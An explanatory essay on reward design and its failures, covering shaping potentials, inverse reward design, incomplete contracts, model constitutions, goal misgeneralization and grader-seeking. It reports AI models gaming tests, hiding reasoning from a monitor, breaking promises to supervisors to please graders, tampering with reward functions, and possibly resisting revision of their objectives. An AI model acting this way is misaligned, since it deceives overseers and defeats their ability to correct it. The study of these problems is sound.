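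Suppose a boat starts at A and can either circle A → B → C → A or leave from C for the finish. Each move loses 1 point and finishing earns 10. To encourage progress, a designer might add 2 points for A → B and 2 for B → C. Each lap then gains 4 points and loses 3, so without discounting (γ = 1) the boat should circle forever. If each bonus were instead the change in a potential assigned to each state, the bonuses would sum to zero over any loop that returns to its starting state.

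Setting the potentials to −4 for A, −2 for B, and 0 for both C and the finish fixes this. The two forward moves still earn 2 points each, but going back from C to A now loses 4 points.

| Route | Original reward | With simple bonuses | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the finish | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| One lap first | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Ten laps first | −23 | 21 | −19 |

The potentials add 4 points to every route, so the order of the routes doesn't change. The undiscounted version of the theorem also assumes that every strategy eventually reaches the end. If a game could end in several places with different potentials, the bonuses could favour one ending over another.

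Klassen quotes a real case of the same mistake. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any addition not based on a potential can change the best strategy in some environment. A designer who uses such an addition therefore needs to know more about the specific environment.

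The theorem guarantees that adding potentials does not change which behaviour is best under the original reward, even if that reward is bad. According to OpenAI, the agent was rewarded only with the game score, and it scored more by circling than by finishing the race. Circling would still have been the better strategy if the researchers had added potentials to that score. They needed a reward for finishing the race before they could have used potentials to guide the boat towards the finish.

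The practical benefit can also be small. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which nobody knows before training. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, but made the results much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

A designer must also be able to detect when progress is undone. Rat farming in Hanoi would have been unprofitable if the city had charged as much for every rat born as it paid for every tail, but no official could count the births. A simulator records every state, so a designer can easily subtract reward for a step backwards.

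### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will make mistakes. The robot in the paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it based on the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. People interpret speech in a similar way. For example, "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

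The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the reward she wrote which rewards she might have meant. If two possible true rewards differ only over something that never occurred in training, the robot can't tell from the written reward which one she meant.

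In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, and then the robot meets some. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the way round takes six. Alice's reward assigns lava no value of its own, but since there was none in training, she could have meant anything by that. The robot considers three possibilities:

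| True value of each lava square | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| −10 | −14 | 4 |
| +10 | 26 | 4 |

A robot that takes the reward literally uses the first row and drives across the lava. A robot that averages the three rows also drives across, because the direct route averages 6. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to keep the robot off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make their robot plan for the worst case, so it goes around the lava to avoid a possible −14.

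The method can also prevent some reward hacking. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. Later it finds lava that one sensor reads as the target and the other reads as grass. Alice's reward relied on one of the sensors, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore heads for a target that both sensors detect. Points and finishing position in a boat race are a similar pair of signals. They go together until the boat finds a lagoon where it can keep scoring points without finishing the race.

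In simulations, robots using this method ran into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had not defined lava as a category. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the familiar types. The classifier labelled some lava as target, which misled the literal robots. Sorting the terrain first also made it harder for the other robots to infer the true reward.

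As the third row of the table shows, this caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even what the paper calls "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. Their method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates the robot considers, and it solves a planning problem as part of the inference. Both are feasible on a small map, but listing the possible true rewards for a chatbot seems very hard.

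Inferring the intent helps only if the agent acts on it. Kerr's insurance clerks could easily have worked out that their managers counted complaints because they wanted accurate payments, but the firm would still have rated the clerks the same way.

### Filling the gaps as contracts do

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in a reward function are normal and mostly unavoidable, as they are in contracts. For example, a buyer might promise $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The wording looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

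Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of a situation, or because working out and writing down every case would cost too much. Others exist because no court could verify whether a term had been met. AI designers have the same difficulties, except that the last is an engineering problem for them, since they may want to reward something that no known method can teach. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, since they may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a judge with better information decide.

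Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A worker with an equally brief contract walks round the vase, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Her employer can expect her to know this without a clause about vases. She can also expect that nobody will blame her for unfinished work if he locks her out.

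An AI system would need something in place of these institutions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that it must be able to predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrong, and must count that judgement against the action. They do not propose a fixed list of norms. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and much worse if the vase is sacred. Fines and dismissal would do little to deter a machine, but people also internalise disapproval as guilt or shame. A designer could imitate this with a penalty whenever the system predicts that a community would condemn its next action.

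This was a conjecture in 2018, and the paper contains no experiments. Language models have since acquired much of the first ability by learning from a lot of text about what people approve of. For example, o3 could recognise that its plan to game a test went against the user's intention, but this did not make it comply.

The second requirement is harder to meet because a penalty for predicted disapproval is another measure. A system can reduce the penalty by behaving better or by making its behaviour harder to notice. Models did the latter when they learned to disguise their reasoning from OpenAI's monitor.

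Economists also propose to remedy incomplete contracts by selling the firm to the agent. An owner, such as a fast-food franchisee, bears the consequences of everything the contract left out. For an AI system, this would mean adding broader results to its reward. A system that labels photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size and penalised for bad publicity, as well as being scored on its labels. Google's image software once labelled black people as gorillas, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that this probably hurt the company on every such measure. Broader rewards would catch some omissions that a narrow score misses. But a mistake causes bad publicity only if people find out about it, and so many things affect a network's growth that the effect of one labelling decision would be almost impossible to detect.

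Leaving gaps in an objective to be renegotiated later is also risky. An employee may demand compensation before she accepts new terms, and an advanced AI system might try to protect its original reward from revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that, before setting the first reward, designers think about how they will change it. One approach is to make the system uncertain about its objective, so that corrections give it useful information.

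### Writing down purposes and reasons

AI companies now also put their intent into words. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic used to train its Claude models on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that it generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out those rules, and to act well where no rule applies. Anthropic compares this with trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists, though it still forbids a few things absolutely.

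OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar public document. It describes how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict.

Leveson argued for recording why each software requirement exists, because a reader who knows a rule's purpose can notice when following its wording would defeat that purpose. The same argument supports giving an AI system the reasons for its rules. It also resembles Boettger and Greer's preference for training people to handle conflicting demands. Both arguments assume someone who cares about the purpose, so an AI system must also be trained to care about it.

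A developer can have a model learn from the text of such a document, or have a second model score answers against it. With scoring, training rewards answers that fit the grader's interpretation of the text. For example, OpenAI wanted a playful personality, but its grader favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) offers some evidence that training can bring a model's behaviour closer to stated principles. The researchers sorted requests into ten categories, such as attempts to elicit hate speech, and trained a model on 756 examples from eight of them. The reward measured how well the model's behaviour agreed with its stated principles. Agreement rose for new requests, for the two categories left out of training, and for principles the model had not trained on.

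This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of right answers. But a model's behaviour can agree with its stated principles and still be bad. One version of the training adjusted the principles instead of the behaviour, and a model that honestly described a bad habit could score well. The improvement was also in the same reward used for training, which is the kind of evidence that misled OpenAI about flattery.

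Evidence from deployed systems is mixed. An explicit limit on using the internet almost entirely stopped GPT-6 Astra from attacking outside targets, whereas requests not to cheat barely affected o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which training on written principles against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

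They also cite Anthropic's findings about Claude Opus 4.8, which the company described in May 2026, four months after publishing the constitution. Early in training, versions of the model speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

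None of this isolates the effect of giving reasons. That would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on rules alone and the other on the same rules with explanations.

Writing down a system's purpose lets people check a measure against it, which is difficult when the intent exists only in the designers' heads. A written purpose doesn't replace the measure, however. After releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI admitted that stating its goals was not enough and that it needed strong tests to back them up.

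### Does a model want its reward?

Economic models of incentives assume that an agent has her own goals and that pay affects how she pursues them. For example, a branch employee at Wells Fargo wanted to keep her job before the bank gave her a sales quota, and the quota changed what she had to do to keep it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward changes the model itself during training and is not a payment to the finished model.

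In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward only strengthens the patterns of computation that led to it. He was responding to many people's assumption that a capable system trained on reward would come to want reward above everything else and would seize control of whatever produced it.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button repeatedly would train the robot to care about buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor, so a robot that wants the rubbish put away should avoid doing that.

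Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in training is always the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their overriding aim.

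The argument does not cover every kind of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes an objection from the writer Gwern that many algorithms do treat reward as their target. Turner limits his essay to methods that directly adjust a model's tendency to act, including a common way of training language models. He accepts that some theoretical agents, which explicitly search for the plan with the highest reward, would take control of their reward if they could.

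In a later essay, TurnTrout withdraws his claim that training could not strengthen a system's thoughts about reward because the system would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such thoughts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a system that primarily pursues the reward signal.

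Turner also distinguishes that pursuit from the gaming that researchers keep finding. A model that stores the expected answers to a test has found an unintended way to complete the task as scored. This does not show that it values the score for its own sake, just as a clerk who overpays a claim need not care about complaint statistics. When an experiment at Anthropic gave models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, they did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in his favour, and it is reasonable support, although a model might leave its reward function alone for other reasons, such as having learned that tampering is forbidden.

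### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even a perfect reward can teach the wrong thing if training strengthens whatever accompanies reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives that name to cases where a system receives correct feedback throughout training but, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there past enemies and obstacles. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

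Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, and its reward became more and more negative. The agent could observe these losses but had never learned to stop following in response, whereas an employee whose pay fell every time she copied a colleague would probably try something else.

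A language model made a milder mistake of this kind. Researchers gave DeepMind's Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before doing a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. This happened without reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to rewards.

More varied training can help. In a simple game, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could collect shields for protection. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time nearly always had monsters around them. In longer games, they kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time had also experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

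This remedy requires the designer to think of a situation in which the intended goal and the learned one would lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues could do that because they knew which two goals they were comparing. Software testers had the same difficulty with the Mars Polar Lander, since a test can reveal only the mistakes that can occur under its conditions.

### When training teaches a model to follow its grader

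The grader is also present whenever training rewards a model. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will score well. A model would behave the same way in either case as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To change what a model believed, researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favoured one style of code and another group, such as users, preferred a different one. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, those styles showed whose preference influenced the model more.

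Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler but less reliable, because some models recognised such prompts as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

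They then tested something more important than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
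| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Documents in which OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference when they also described a grader that rewarded completion. When the preferences were reversed, so that the leadership wanted completion and the grader rewarded honesty, the model mostly kept its word. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

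This result is uncomfortable for anyone writing a constitution. A constitution is also a statement of what the developer wants, and in these runs such statements mattered less than what the model believed about its grader. But these versions of o3 lacked the safety training in which a company would normally use its written principles, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The finding also comes from only one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the documents work reliably. When they checked the method on models deliberately trained to please users, it wrongly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations, though they blame the training of those models more than the method.

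A separate comparison supports the main result. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two openly available models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to alter the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

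The study does not settle the dispute over Turner's claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader influence what it does, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner's prediction concerns a system that would reliably give up the task to get the reward and that tries to influence the reward signal. The o3 versions that broke their promises were still completing the task. But the results do undermine the hope that a model won't reason about reward because it was never trained to.

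### How far the comparison with pay holds

Economic models are still useful for predicting what training will encourage. If a reward counts a worthless activity or omits a valuable one, training shifts the AI's behaviour much as a bonus shifts an employee's effort, and a stronger incentive makes the distortion worse. The comparison is weaker once the reward stops, because a habit learned in training can persist without it, as o3's gaming and ChatGPT's goblins did.

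Pay can also change who does the work, as it did at Safelite, and this effect is more like training. Reinforcement learning also selects, but among ways of behaving within one model. The behaviours it keeps depend on what the model was already inclined to do and on how the model interprets the task. This may be why giving a model permission to game a test can prevent wider misbehaviour even though the reward stays the same.

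The late versions of o3 were more like employees than the early ones in that they acted on beliefs about what somebody would reward, and changed their behaviour when those beliefs changed. This makes the usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal, training on new test cases, less promising. Moving the coin exposes an agent that only runs to the right. But a model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward will pass every new test that the grader scores correctly, so adding more of these tests won't produce errors for training to correct.
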